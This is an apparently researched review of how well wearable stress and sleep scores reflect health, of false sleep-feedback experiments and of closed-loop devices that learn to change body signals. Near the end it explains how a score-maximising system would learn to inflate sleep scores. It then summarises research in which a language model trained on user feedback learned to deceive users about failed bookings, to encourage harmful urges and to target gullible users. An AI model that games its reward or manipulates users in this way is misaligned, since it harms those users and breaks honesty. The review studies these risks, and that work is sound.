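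*Identifying Burnout in Pediatric Clinicians Using Wearable Biometric Data* describes Garmin's sleep score as a combination of sleep duration, movement, other body signals and estimated sleep stages. A readiness score combines several measures to estimate how much the wearer can take on that day. Apple announced one, on a scale from 0 to 10, on September 9, 2026. Topol notes that heart rate variability (HRV) is the main input to most such scores.

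The choice of weights matters a lot. Suppose an app compares HRV (h), sleep (s) and resting heart rate (r) with the wearer's own averages, in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning better than usual. It then calculates

$$\text{readiness} = 5 + 2\,(w_h h + w_s s + w_r r).$$

One morning the wearer's HRV is one standard deviation worse than usual, sleep is one better, and resting heart rate is normal. With weights of 0.5 for HRV and 0.3 for sleep, the score is 4.6, slightly below average. If the company swaps the two weights, the score is 5.4, slightly above average. From the same night's data, one version of the app would suggest a rest day and the other a workout. To find out which weights are better, the company would have to compare the scores with something else, such as how well people perform or feel later that day.

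Many validation studies check only whether the sensor gets the same HRV as an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Topol cites a study of 13 healthy adults in which Oura, Whoop and Garmin devices did well, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 and average errors of 6% to 10%. But in a study of more than 900 adults, optical HRV readings agreed poorly with ECG readings across many chronic diseases. The optical readings may be least reliable for the people with the most reason to worry about their health. Topol also wore or slept on four devices for a week, and they gave conflicting results on how a given day compared with the days before.

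Even if a sensor were perfectly accurate, following its score might not make anyone healthier. Companies now market HRV and readiness scores as signs of future disease, biological age and the health of the nervous system, but Topol says "none of this has been proven". This lack of proof doesn't show that the scores are useless. A good test would randomly assign people either to follow their readiness score or to train and rest as they please, then compare their health a year later.

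### Stress scores and people's own reports

*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of watch scores with feelings. The researchers gave students in the Netherlands Garmin watches for 85 days and sent four short surveys a day to their phones. Up to 781 students had enough data for the analyses, including 730 for stress. The researchers compared each student's answers with the watch's average reading over the surrounding half hour, or with the previous night's sleep. The table shows how the reading changed when a student's answer was one point higher on a seven-point scale.

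| Statement | Watch measure | Change per point | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel stressed right now" | Stress score (0 to 100) | 0.49 points higher | 0.026 |
| "I feel tired right now" | "Body battery" energy score (0 to 100) | 1.55 points lower | −0.082 |
| "Last night, I slept well" | Time asleep | About 20 minutes longer | 0.26 |

At this rate, going from "not at all" stressed to "very much" stressed would raise the watch's score by only three points. Time of day mattered far more, and scores were about 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning. The relationship between felt stress and the score also varied a lot between students. Judging by the spread Siepe and colleagues estimated, about a third of students tended to have lower scores when they felt more stressed.

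Random error can't explain such a weak link. Even if three quarters of the variation in both measures were noise, a correlation of 0.026 would imply a true correlation of only about 0.1. The result also held when the researchers averaged the watch data over periods from 15 minutes to four hours.

Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025) reports that when the watches indicated stress, the students wearing them rarely felt stressed. That is partly because the students rarely reported much stress at any time. The study is a poor guide to severe stress, because the students' average stress rating was only 2.4 out of 7 and the researchers had excluded people with moderate or severe depression.

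The sleep result is more encouraging, but students may have looked at the watch before rating their sleep. If a good reading made them feel better rested, that explains some of the agreement between their ratings and the watch.

About 57% of the raw stress scores were between 0 and 25, with an unusual cluster at 25, the highest score that still counts as no stress. Siepe and colleagues speculate that the formula may be designed to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. If so, the score already sacrifices some accuracy to keep customers comfortable.

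### Why excitement looks like distress

A watch can use its motion sensor to detect that someone is climbing stairs, but it has no comparable way to tell fear from delight, which both raise heart rate. In *Are you stressed or just excited?*, van der Mee and colleagues tested this in 95 students who reported their emotions five times a day for 28 days. Garmin's stress score rose with moderate and strong positive emotions but had no significant link to negative ones. It was lower when students felt calmer or more relaxed.

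The score therefore seems to measure how far someone is from relaxed. For a healthy student in an ordinary month, a high score may more often reflect enthusiasm than distress. In an interview with VU Amsterdam, Van der Mee gives the example of her husband playing a video game. His heart rate rises because he is excited, and a watch would count that as stress.

Simpler measures may track stress better. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), heart rate alone tracked reported stress more closely than Garmin's score did, although the score uses heart rate data. Illness can raise the score. Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which the same model of watch gave higher stress scores after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects.

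This ambiguity would matter more if software acted on the score. An app that learned to lower a user's stress score could do so by steering them away from parties, games and first dates. *From Wearable Data to Personalized and Actionable Health Insights* (Brown, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with seven students, whose HRV fell by an average of 7 to 13 milliseconds with mindfulness exercises, while deliberate rest lowered their Garmin stress scores by 10 to 14 points. An app that tried to raise HRV might discourage users like these from doing mindfulness exercises. The pilot was small and had no control group, so its figures may not hold for anyone else, but an app learning from a new user would also have little data, and that data would be noisy.

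### What false sleep readings do

If a made-up reading affects people, the effect must come from what they believe. A good reading can work as a placebo, and a bad one as a nocebo, which is harm caused by a negative expectation.

For *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, Draganich and Erdal (2014) told 50 students that a new technique could measure the previous night's sleep from the body's signals the next day. They said that people who spend less than 20% of the night in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, tend to do worse on tests of learning and memory, and that people above 25% tend to do better. Each student wore electrodes for five minutes, then watched the experimenter pretend to calculate their REM percentage from a fake spreadsheet. The result was either 16.2% or 28.7%, assigned at random.

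The students then took a hard arithmetic test. A recording played a digit every 1.6 seconds, and they had to add each one to the digit before it. The experimenter knew what each student had been told, so Draganich and Erdal repeated the experiment with a tester who did not know. They also added three more tests. The second experiment had 114 students, of whom 56 received a false reading.

| Test | Told they slept badly | Told they slept well | Published average |
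|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, first experiment | 22.1 | 34.8 | 36.0 |
| Arithmetic, second experiment | 26.2 | 32.2 | 36.0 |
| Naming words by first letter | 43.9 | 51.0 | 43.5 |
| Matching symbols to digits | 59.8 | 64.2 (not significant) | 61.9 |
| Repeating digits | 7.1 | 7.3 (not significant) | 6.0 |

The arithmetic results look like a nocebo effect, because the students with bad news fell well below the published average. The word test looks more like a placebo effect, because the students with good news rose above it. But the published averages come from different people, and the paper gives no average scores for its own control groups, so it can't reliably show which group the false reading changed.

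The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the first experiment, the arithmetic gap was about two standard deviations, which is implausibly large for a few sentences about REM sleep. It fell to about 0.8 when the tester didn't know which group each student was in. Some of the remaining gap may come from students doing what they thought was expected of them. The control groups don't rule this out, because they knew the study was about sleep but hadn't been told that they should expect to do badly.

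No other team appears to have published a direct replication. The closest study is *Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance* (2020), an exploratory study of only 16 participants that used fast or slow clocks to mislead people about whether they had been given five or eight hours to sleep. Results from other kinds of suggestion are mixed. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* describes an experiment in which people heard a tone that would supposedly help or harm their thinking. The suggestion strongly changed people's judgments of their performance without changing the performance itself.

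#### A false reading on the wrist

*Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment closer to everyday use. The researchers gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that appeared to measure their sleep. When the participants got up, the watch displayed a false result, good for 31 of them and bad for 32. The participants rated their symptoms just before seeing the result and several times afterwards, and took computer tests that evening.

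By evening, people given the false bad result felt less alert than people given the false good one, by 0.79 standard deviations, and more sleepy and tired, by 0.55. The groups' reaction speed on a vigilance test differed by 0.12 standard deviations, which was not significant, though with 63 people the true difference could be as large as 0.6.

The experiment had no group that received an accurate result or no result, so the gap could come from good news helping, bad news hurting, or both. An earlier study by Semler and Harvey suggests that bad news hurts. According to Massive Science's summary, telling people with insomnia that they had slept poorly made their day worse, regardless of how they had actually slept.

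#### A score that made no difference

Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, asked 54 adults who considered themselves good sleepers to keep a sleep diary for a week. They then emailed each person a sleep score, supposedly calculated from the diary, of either 92 out of 100 with a smiling face or 22 with an unhappy one. Among the 46 who provided complete data, a bad score did not significantly increase racing thoughts at bedtime or worsen sleep over the next week.

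This doesn't contradict the insomnia experiment, because Robson and colleagues measured how people slept, while Gavriloff and colleagues measured how people felt during the day. People may also believe a watch more readily than an email, and the researchers report no check on whether anyone believed the score. The participants may have been poor sleepers too, since they averaged 9.3 on a standard sleep questionnaire, where a score above 5 usually indicates poor sleep. One bad score probably does little to the average person's sleep at night, though a modest effect remains possible.

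### Trusting the score too much

The insomnia experiment comes close to testing judgement dependence directly. Participants rated how they felt before receiving a false result, and their later ratings shifted in its direction. However, the experiment lasted only one day, so it can't show that people who use trackers for months get worse at judging their own sleep.

Draganich and Erdal tried to make students doubt their own judgment by telling them that people's impressions of their sleep bear little relation to the truth. Even so, some students seem to have kept trusting their own impressions. Among the 27 who were told they had slept badly, those who felt they had slept deeply did better on the word test (a correlation of 0.52). This did not happen on the arithmetic test, and the word test result may be due to chance.

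Marketing that presents a reading as objective can have a similar effect. Van der Mee warns that many people believe a stress reading and start to worry, which can make a false reading come true. The next score might then rise, and the wearer would take the rise as confirmation.

More frequent readings give people more chances to worry. Topol reports that Apple is making its watch provide HRV readings 24 times as often. Suppose a healthy wearer has a 5% chance of getting an alarming reading each time. They would get one about every three weeks with one reading a day, but more than one a day on average with 24, even though their health hasn't changed.

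AI chatbots can add an explanation to the score. Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026) describes an engineer in India who gave Claude his calendar and heart-rate data and asked which colleague was causing him stress. Claude named a "prime suspect". But heart rate can also rise because a colleague is funny or attractive, or because the engineer climbed two flights of stairs to reach their office. A wearer can dismiss a stress score of 70 more easily than a plausible explanation that names a person.

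#### Orthosomnia

In 2017, Kelly Baron and colleagues described patients who had become preoccupied with improving their tracker's sleep data. They called the problem orthosomnia, "a perfectionistic quest for the ideal sleep". Robson and colleagues note that it can lead to sleep problems that need treatment. *Does changing perceptions of sleep by incorporating sleep wearables improve insomnia?*, a trial protocol, suggests that one cause is devices that compare users with the general population but give them little help interpreting the result.

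Case reports like Baron's show that some people with trackers become anxious about sleep. They can't show that the tracker caused the anxiety, because people who already worry about sleep are more likely to buy a tracker, check it often and end up in a sleep clinic. A survey that found worse sleep among people who check their trackers often would have the same weakness.

Experiments provide some indirect evidence that trackers can cause lasting sleep anxiety. Robson and colleagues cite research in which watching the clock at night increased worry and disturbed sleep, even in healthy sleepers. Checking the time on a tracker at night could plausibly do the same. The false-score experiments show that a bad reading can make people with insomnia feel worse the next day, but none showed people bad scores night after night. Trackers probably do cause lasting sleep anxiety in some people, though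 how many is unknown. People who already have insomnia or perfectionist habits seem most at risk.

### When an accurate reading helps

An accurate reading can calm people. According to The Psychologist, people with insomnia in an earlier study saw their real data from a wrist motion sensor and learned that they had been overestimating how long they took to fall asleep. Their anxiety about sleep then eased. The nine "misperceivers" in the Salzburg neurofeedback trial, who complained of insomnia but slept normally in the laboratory, might have benefited in the same way.

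Tracking may also help when people add information that the sensor can't detect. Brown and colleagues had students tag events in their day and view the tags alongside their heart data. One student noticed that their stress peaked before meetings and fell during them, and decided to try positive self-talk beforehand. This is only an anecdote, but the student used the data to test their own idea rather than to find out how they felt.

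Other users get little from their data. David Shaywitz, who wrote the Timmerman Report article, tried a Whoop band at least twice and gave up each time because it hardly changed what he did. A runner quoted in the article said an HRV reading of 60 gave him "more stress than clarity", and he now asks Claude to explain such numbers.

### The case for a flattering score

If good news makes people feel better, an app could improve its users' days by exaggerating how well they slept. A system trained to maximize reported wellbeing would tend to learn this without anyone intending it. Let x be the number of points that the app adds to an honest score. Suppose each point raises reported wellbeing by k, but users trust inflated scores less, which costs c times the square of x. The net gain and the most rewarding amount of flattery are

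$$G(x) = kx - cx^2, \qquad x^{*} = \frac{k}{2c}.$$

If k is 0.1 and c is 0.005, the best choice is to add 10 points, so a night that deserves 62 appears as 72. A larger penalty for lost trust would reduce the exaggeration but would not eliminate it as long as k is above zero. The exaggeration would also be hard to notice, because the system would settle on an amount that most users still believe.

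The experiments suggest that k is above zero for people with insomnia, at least for a day. None of them included accurate feedback as a baseline, so the gain from flattering scores could be much smaller than the difference between the effects of good and bad news. The gain might also fade as users notice that they feel terrible after nights with high scores.

A flattering sleep score might benefit people by improving how they view their sleep. Researchers at the University of Warwick, quoted by Neuroscience News, concluded that people's own view of their sleep matters to their wellbeing, and the sensor's measure does not. But their study was observational, and people in a good mood may rate both their sleep and their day more highly. Sleep also does more than make people feel rested. The Conversation's *Think positively about sleep by all means* points out that lack of sleep affects stress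 hormones, metabolism and immunity, and nobody has shown that a flattering score protects those.

In the insomnia experiment, people given good news about their sleep felt more alert but did not clearly react faster. A more immediate danger, then, is that someone who has slept four hours and sees a score of 85 may feel fit to drive but brake just as slowly as they would have without the score.

An app can give accurate scores to people who sleep better than they think without making them feel worse, because the truth is good news. For someone who really does sleep badly, an accurate score may make the next day a little worse, but it may also persuade them to see a doctor, who finds a treatable breathing disorder. A system that learns from the next day's mood rating will detect the drop in mood but miss the benefit, which comes months later.

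## AI systems that read the body and choose the response

Several recent prototypes choose a response to the body's signals automatically, whereas a watch shows a score and its wearer decides what to do. The prototypes start a meditation, warm the ear or send a magnetic pulse into the brain. Unlike HIRREM, the insomnia treatment, some of them also learn from the results. Such software could make the proxy problem worse, because it can try ways of changing a signal far more persistently than a person can.

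Most of the new systems learn very little. *EarStreAM* (Hummel, Bertog and colleagues, 2026) describes earphones that start a spoken meditation when the wearer seems stressed. *Calmables* (Zitz, Inoue and colleagues, 2026), from the same Karlsruhe institute, presents an earpiece that warms the ear when heart rate rises. In the game *NieNie* (Yu and Wang, 2025), players squeeze a soft device to a rhythm that depends on their heart data. More ambitiously, *When Neural Implant meets Multimodal LLM* (Wang and Wen, 2025) proposes linking a brain implant to a language model to treat PTSD.

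Only two systems used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and repeats those that earn more reward. One chose when to put people under time pressure (Xu and Zhang, 2025, *Cognitive Exoskeleton*). The other timed magnetic pulses to the brain (Humaidan, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS*).

| System | Stage | Signal | Goal or reward | Possible actions | Does the system learn? | People and comparison | Result | Measured with device off? |
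|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarStreAM | Demonstration | Heart rate and HRV | Heart rate back at baseline | Start, continue or stop a meditation | Only the user's baseline | None | None | No |
| Calmables | Demonstration with a small placebo test | Heart rate | Heart rate back near baseline | Turn ear warmth on or off | Only the user's baseline | 18 people; unheated lookalike | Warmth rated more relaxing | No |
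| NieNie | Demonstration | Heart rate, HRV, squeezing | Lower stress estimate | Change the rhythm and messages | Stress detector trained in advance | None | None | No |
| Wang and Wen's implant | Proposal | Brain activity, watch data, video, sound | Fewer PTSD symptoms | Stimulate the brain; play calming sounds or images | Planned | None | None | No |
| Cognitive Exoskeleton | Trial | Response time, not a body signal | Faster answers | Show or hide a progress bar | Yes, on simulated users, then fixed | 79 people; bar shown at random | 5.3% faster, against 1.1% | Not as a test of lasting benefit |
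| Humaidan and colleagues' stimulator | Trial | Brain rhythm and muscle response | Larger or smaller muscle response | Pick one of eight moments for a pulse | Yes, during the session | 25 people; random timing | Larger responses when that was the goal | Brain activity 30 minutes later, no behaviour |

### Thermostats for stress

EarStreAM compares heart rate and heart rate variability (HRV) with the wearer's baseline every three seconds. By default, it starts a meditation when heart rate stays more than 10% above baseline and HRV more than 10% below, unless the wearer has recently been moving. A language model writes the meditation in segments of about 280 words, and a synthetic voice reads them aloud. The software checks heart rate after each segment and stops once heart rate is back at baseline.

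The system works like a thermostat and does not adjust its behavior based on whether earlier meditations worked. To protect privacy, the public demonstration keeps the wearer's readings out of the language model's instructions, so in that version the readings control when the meditation starts and stops but do not affect its wording.

The stopping rule would also make almost any meditation look effective. Suppose a user's heart rate climbs from 70 to 80 during a tense phone call and settles within five minutes of the call ending. The log would show a stressed user, then a meditation, then a calm user, even if the user would have calmed down just as quickly without the meditation. To find out whether the meditation helped, the software would have to withhold it at random on some occasions.

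Calmables similarly uses a smart ring to measure resting heart rate for 30 seconds, then warms an earpiece when heart rate rises three standard deviations above the average. For someone who averages 70 beats per minute with a standard deviation of 2, warming would start above 76 and stop below about 71. In the guided demonstration, people breathe faster and faster to raise their heart rate, then breathe normally while their ears are warm, so their heart rate would probably fall even without the warmth.

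Zitz and colleagues compared the warmth with a placebo. After a stressful laboratory task, 18 people spent 15 minutes wearing either the heated earpiece or an identical-looking one that stayed cold. The heated group rated their relaxation at 5.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, and the placebo group rated theirs at 2.8. The difference is large, but the reported averages imply groups of only eight and ten, and participants could tell whether their ears were warm. The comparison also can't show whether heart rate is a useful trigger, because no group received warmth at random times. Zitz and colleagues call heart rate a control signal and not a reliable detector of stress.

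NieNie has a more elaborate detector, a neural network that estimates the probability that the player is stressed. Yu and Wang trained it on skin conductance, skin temperature and heart rate, but the finished system uses heart rate and HRV from an Apple Watch, so the network may do badly in the game. They report strong accuracy on held-out data but give no figure. They also cut the recordings into windows that overlapped by half. If they then split the windows at random, many test windows shared half their data with training windows, which would make the test too easy. Squeezing can also raise heart rate, so the game may disturb the signal it responds to.

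#### The implant proposal

In Wang and Wen's plan, an implant would stimulate the amygdala when theta activity there surged, while a language model monitored data from smart glasses and a watch for triggers. The main evidence they cite for the implant is a pilot in which two patients' PTSD symptoms eased over a year of such stimulation. With only two patients and no comparison, the pilot can show that the procedure is possible but provides little evidence about whether it works.

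The evidence for the wearable half is also weaker than it looks. Wang and Wen cite a study of 99 veterans in which an algorithm detected episodes of high arousal from watch data with 83% accuracy. But if 83% of the moments in a dataset are calm, an algorithm that never reports high arousal is also 83% accurate. The area under the curve, which is less affected by this imbalance, was 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

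One good feature of the plan is that patients would rely less on the implant as the wearable system improved. They might come to depend on the glasses instead, but glasses are easier to remove than an implant.

### An algorithm rewarded by a muscle twitch

Humaidan and colleagues' system comes closest to real optimization of a body signal. It uses transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse into the brain. A pulse over the area that controls the hand makes a finger muscle twitch. The size of the twitch depends partly on when the pulse arrives in the mu rhythm, a brain wave of roughly ten cycles a second over the movement areas. This system had to find the best point on the wave for each person, whereas earlier researchers chose a point in advance and used it for everyone.

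It used a method called deep Q-learning, which has four parts.

1. **State.** This is the information available when the algorithm makes a choice. Here it was little more than a record of earlier choices and their results.
2. **Action.** The algorithm picked one of eight points on the wave. A separate device predicted when that point would arrive and triggered a pair of pulses, first over a planning area and six milliseconds later over the hand area.
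3. **Reward.** Electrodes on the hand measured the twitch. In sessions meant to enlarge it, the reward was the current average twitch minus 1.5 times the baseline average. In sessions meant to shrink it, the reward was 0.7 times the baseline average minus the current average.
4. **Update.** The algorithm adjusted its estimate of how much reward each action brings.

The standard Q-learning update is

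$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, r is the reward, and s′ is the next state. The learning rate α sets how much each result changes the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. In the deep version, a neural network produces the estimates, and training adjusts the network to reduce the quantity in brackets.

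Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline twitch is 1 millivolt, α is 0.1, γ is zero, and every estimate starts at −0.5. A pulse on the rising part of the wave gives 1.3 millivolts. The reward is 1.3 − 1.5 = −0.2, so the estimate for that point rises to −0.47. A pulse on the falling part gives 0.9 millivolts and a reward of −0.6, so its estimate drops to −0.51. The algorithm will now favour the rising part. Both rewards are negative because neither twitch reached the 1.5-millivolt target, but the algorithm only compares the estimates with each other.

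#### What the algorithm achieved

After the 400 learning trials in each session, the researchers tested the point the algorithm had chosen most often. When the goal was a larger twitch, pulses at that point produced twitches about 38% larger than at baseline (p = .009), while pulses at random points produced no significant change. When the goal was a smaller twitch, twitches shrank by about 11%, which was not significant, but the results for the two goals differed significantly (p = .02). Sessions with random timing throughout also showed no significant change, though the paper includes no direct comparison between them and the learning sessions.

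When people repeated a session with the same goal, the algorithm never chose the same point twice. Humaidan and colleagues take this as a sign that the best point moves from day to day, but a noisy algorithm could also produce this pattern. With eight options, two random choices would match one time in eight, so about 13 repeat pairs would contain no match nearly a fifth of the time. About two thirds of the choices did fall on the half of the wave that earlier research would predict, so they were not purely random.

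A slightly tense muscle twitches more, which gave the algorithm an obvious shortcut. In Paluch's beta training, half the trained students found a similar shortcut. In this study, the researchers measured tension just before each pulse, and it was too high in fewer than 1% of trials. Participants also had less chance to learn the trick because they saw no score.

Half an hour later, twitches at the chosen point were about 33% above baseline in the sessions meant to enlarge them and about 38% above in the sessions meant to shrink them. Hundreds of pulses probably made the hand area more excitable, whatever their timing. If so, the pulses had a slow effect that worked against the goal of shrinking twitches, and the algorithm could not take it into account because its rewards came seconds after each pulse. Similarly, a system that picks evening sounds by how much they lower heart rate in ten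 minutes could miss their effect on sleep.

Resting connectivity between the two stimulated brain areas matched the goals more closely. It increased after sessions meant to enlarge the twitch and did not change significantly after the others. But connectivity, like twitch size, is a proxy, and nobody tested whether participants could move their hands any better, which is what a stroke patient would want.

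### A policy trained on simulated people

Xu and Zhang rewarded their system when participants answered arithmetic problems quickly, which is closer to what a user might want. Participants had to judge, for example, whether 74 − 38 is divisible by 7. For each problem, the system could show or hide a progress bar that filled over five seconds. Participants hurried to beat the bar even though it had no effect on the task.

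The state consisted of the person's average response time and their ten most recent response times. The reward for each answer was the person's starting response time minus their latest one. A further reward at the end was positive if the overall reduction exceeded 10.5%.

Training the algorithm on real people would have taken too long, so Xu and Zhang first built simulated users from 25,000 real answers and trained it on them for about 50,000 steps. They then stopped updating its policy and tested it on students, who each did 100 problems with the bar under the software's control and 100 without it. In a second group, the bar appeared at random on half the problems.

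The learned policy cut response times by 5.3%, compared with 1.1% for the random bar (p = .025). Accuracy, attention and anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. Learned timing therefore worked, but the improvement was only about half the 10.5% target that the policy had met with simulated users. The simulated response times had been wrong by 30% on average, about three times the improvement that the policy was meant to find.

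The target came from an earlier dataset in which a random bar cut response times by 10.5%. In the new experiment, it cut them by about a tenth as much. Xu and Zhang had picked the random bar as the best of several methods, so some regression to the mean was likely.

The policy showed the bar on more than half of the first 20 problems and then less often. Perhaps anyone would have benefited from pressure early on and less later, in which case the software did not need to track each person's performance. Adding a yoked group, shown the bar at times chosen for other people, would test this.

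The reward also left out how people felt, so the policy was not trained to avoid making them anxious. One participant said the bar made him faster but more anxious, though average anxiety did not rise more than in the random group.

#### Who is doing the learning?

A system's reward can rise without any improvement in its software. *PulseRide* (2025) describes a robotic wheelchair that learns to keep its user at a moderate level of exertion. Its average reward climbed, dropped when the researchers prompted users to go faster, and recovered when the users returned to a moderate speed. At least part of the change in reward therefore came from users following instructions.

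The time needed to collect rewards may also explain why the stress systems don't learn. The brain stimulator received a reward every two or three seconds, or 400 in about 17 minutes. A system that learned from one daily wellbeing rating would need 13 months to collect as many. *Sleep Modulation* (2025) suggests adding people's daytime functioning to the reward for a system that adjusts their sleep. That would be a much better target than deep sleep alone, but designers in a hurry will be tempted to rely on sleep measures, which would arrive every night and take less effort from the user.

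### Do prompts work better at stressful moments?

A simpler use of body signals is to decide when to send a prompt, such as a reminder to breathe slowly. Researchers can test this in a micro-randomized trial, which randomizes each occasion instead of each person. At every suitable moment, software randomly sends or withholds the prompt.

The occasions without a prompt are essential because stress tends to fall after a peak anyway. Suppose stress falls by 1 point after prompts at stressful moments and by 0.2 after prompts at calm ones. If it falls by 0.8 after stressful moments without a prompt, and not at all after calm ones, then each prompt lowered stress by 0.2 points at either time, and using the sensor to time prompts had no benefit. Without that comparison, stressful moments would look like a much better time to intervene.

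*Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger, 2025) reports two trials of sensor-triggered prompts, with 60 and 50 healthy young adults. For one day, a chest sensor measured how each person's heart rate variability (HRV) normally changed with movement. Over the next three days, a phone sent a prompt when HRV was clearly lower than movement could explain for 13 of the past 28 minutes, and also at random times. Each prompt led to a one-minute exercise, either slow breathing in the first trial or mindful breathing or looking at an object in the second.

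People felt slightly less stressed after the exercises, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale in the first trial and 0.07 in the second. Stress fell by about the same amount whether the prompt was random or triggered by low HRV. In the first trial, this comparison depended on a minority of participants, because 40 of the 60 never received a prompt triggered by low HRV. In the second, most people did, and stress ratings did not differ significantly between the two types of prompt, which suggests that people did not feel noticeably more stressed when their HRV was low.

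HRV rose more after triggered prompts, by about 13% in the first trial. It had started about 30% lower, so some recovery was likely without any exercise. Schwerdtfeger and colleagues checked this by finding similar periods of low HRV in which the phone had sent no prompt, and HRV rose less after those. But the phone often sent no prompt because it had already sent one within the past hour. HRV may have stayed low despite that earlier exercise, which would make these periods a poor comparison.

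Although both trials are called "microrandomized", neither randomly withheld prompts when HRV was low, so they can't show whether prompting at those moments is better than not prompting. In an earlier webinar, *Developing just in time adaptive interventions (JITAIs) to counter stress*, Schwerdtfeger said that using such triggers in daily life seemed premature. The trials' results for felt stress give little reason to change that view.

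In *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Vinci (2025) gave 38 people who were trying to quit smoking a chest strap, wrist sensors and a phone. At random, the phone either sent a short mindfulness or motivational message or sent nothing. The study was meant to include moments when the sensors detected distress or smoking, but they failed to detect these as intended, so the analysis covered only moments classed as calm or smoke-free.

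In the final week, people who had used the system as intended reported less negative feeling after receiving a message than after receiving none. Vinci examined seven outcomes over three overlapping periods, so this result could be due to chance. If it is real, it shows that a message can help at a calm moment, a benefit that doesn't require a stress sensor.

The protocol for *Sense2Stop* (2021), another smoking study, describes a trial that would show whether prompts help and whether they help more under stress. Software classifies each minute as probably stressed or probably not, then randomly sends or withholds a prompt in both kinds of minute. Until a trial of this kind reports a benefit, the only reason to believe stress-triggered prompts work is that it seems plausible.

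#### Learning which exercise to suggest

Choosing the right exercise may matter more than choosing the right moment. *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (2024) describes a system whose reward was the drop in users' self-reported stress rather than a change in a body signal. Before one group had any exercises, its stress rose by 0.14 points between ratings on a seven-point scale. Stress later fell by 0.39 points with randomly chosen exercises and by 0.64 points with exercises matched to the person and situation.

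By those averages, about two thirds of the improvement came from doing any exercise at all and a third from the matching. The first effect is hard to interpret because the period without exercises came earlier, and because people who have just done a stress exercise may feel they ought to report less stress. The matching result is more convincing because both groups did exercises.

### Advice on a score

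An AI health coach that reads a low readiness score and suggests a rest day is giving advice. It becomes an optimizer if it records the suggestion, checks the score afterward, and adjusts its next suggestion based on the result. The difference is easy to miss because the user may see the same message either way.

Brown and colleagues' tool for students is clearly on the advice side, since it displays data and leaves the choices to the user. But its charts colour a rise in HRV green and a fall red, which could discourage students from doing the mindfulness exercises that lowered HRV in the pilot. Users can also compare readings over any window from 5 to 120 minutes before and after an activity, so someone who tries enough windows will find one that makes almost any activity seem to work.

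*Which coworker stresses you out most?* (Sood, 2026) seems to report the case described earlier, in which Claude named a stressful colleague. Pankaj Tanwar ranked his colleagues by how much his heart rate rose in meetings with them. He used minute-by-minute heart rate data from his Whoop band, data the company does not normally provide. This was only an analysis, but an assistant that used the ranking to decline invitations and then updated it from his next readings would be optimizing his heart rate, perhaps to the detriment of his job.

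Newer assistants could start choosing responses by their effect on the user's body without anyone planning it. *Doctors built an AI stress pal that picks body signals* (Mangalam, 2026) describes an assistant that uses watches, phones and earbuds to detect changes in a person's emotional state and offer more personal support. If an assistant like this stores past conversations and detects that its user's heart rate fell after it suggested cancelling plans, it may suggest cancelling again, even though no engineer gave it heart rate as a reward.

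A company can also optimize a score across all its users while each user receives what looks like ordinary advice. It might test two versions of a message on thousands of people and keep the one followed by higher HRV. A version that recommends more slow breathing just before the nightly reading could raise measured HRV, and so be kept, without improving anyone's health. A buyer can't tell whether a commercial coach is an optimizer without knowing what the company measures when it decides which advice to keep.

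## Language models trained on people's reactions

A company that keeps whichever message is followed by a better score is learning from its users' reactions. Training a language model on reactions works similarly. The model writes replies, people respond with a thumbs-up or a heart, and training makes replies like the popular ones more likely. In neurofeedback, some people learned to tense their foreheads because it raised the score. In this kind of training, the model learns instead, and it can raise its score only by affecting a person.

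Most of the evidence comes from language models trained on ratings and emoji. None of the models described below was trained on heart rate or a stress score, so any claim about the effects of such training is an inference.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the early experiment on this question. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeated four steps:

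1. The model replied to simulated users, played by another language model.
2. The simulator rated the replies from 1 to 10, as that user might.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
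|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage gambling, drug use or theft |
| Booking, with a tool that always failed | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Advice that led to a risk they then enjoyed | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

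The model behaved well in nearly all cases at first, but it began giving harmful replies within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing.

#### Finding the susceptible users

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some users had profiles that described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded harmful replies. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

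The model also learned to target susceptible users without the word "gullible" to identify them. When the two kinds of user differed only in their favourite colour, it learned to target the ones who liked red, and learned this faster. In another version, both kinds opened the conversation identically, so the model had to tell them apart by what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. A coach that also had a user's heart data would have many more clues about what each user responds to.

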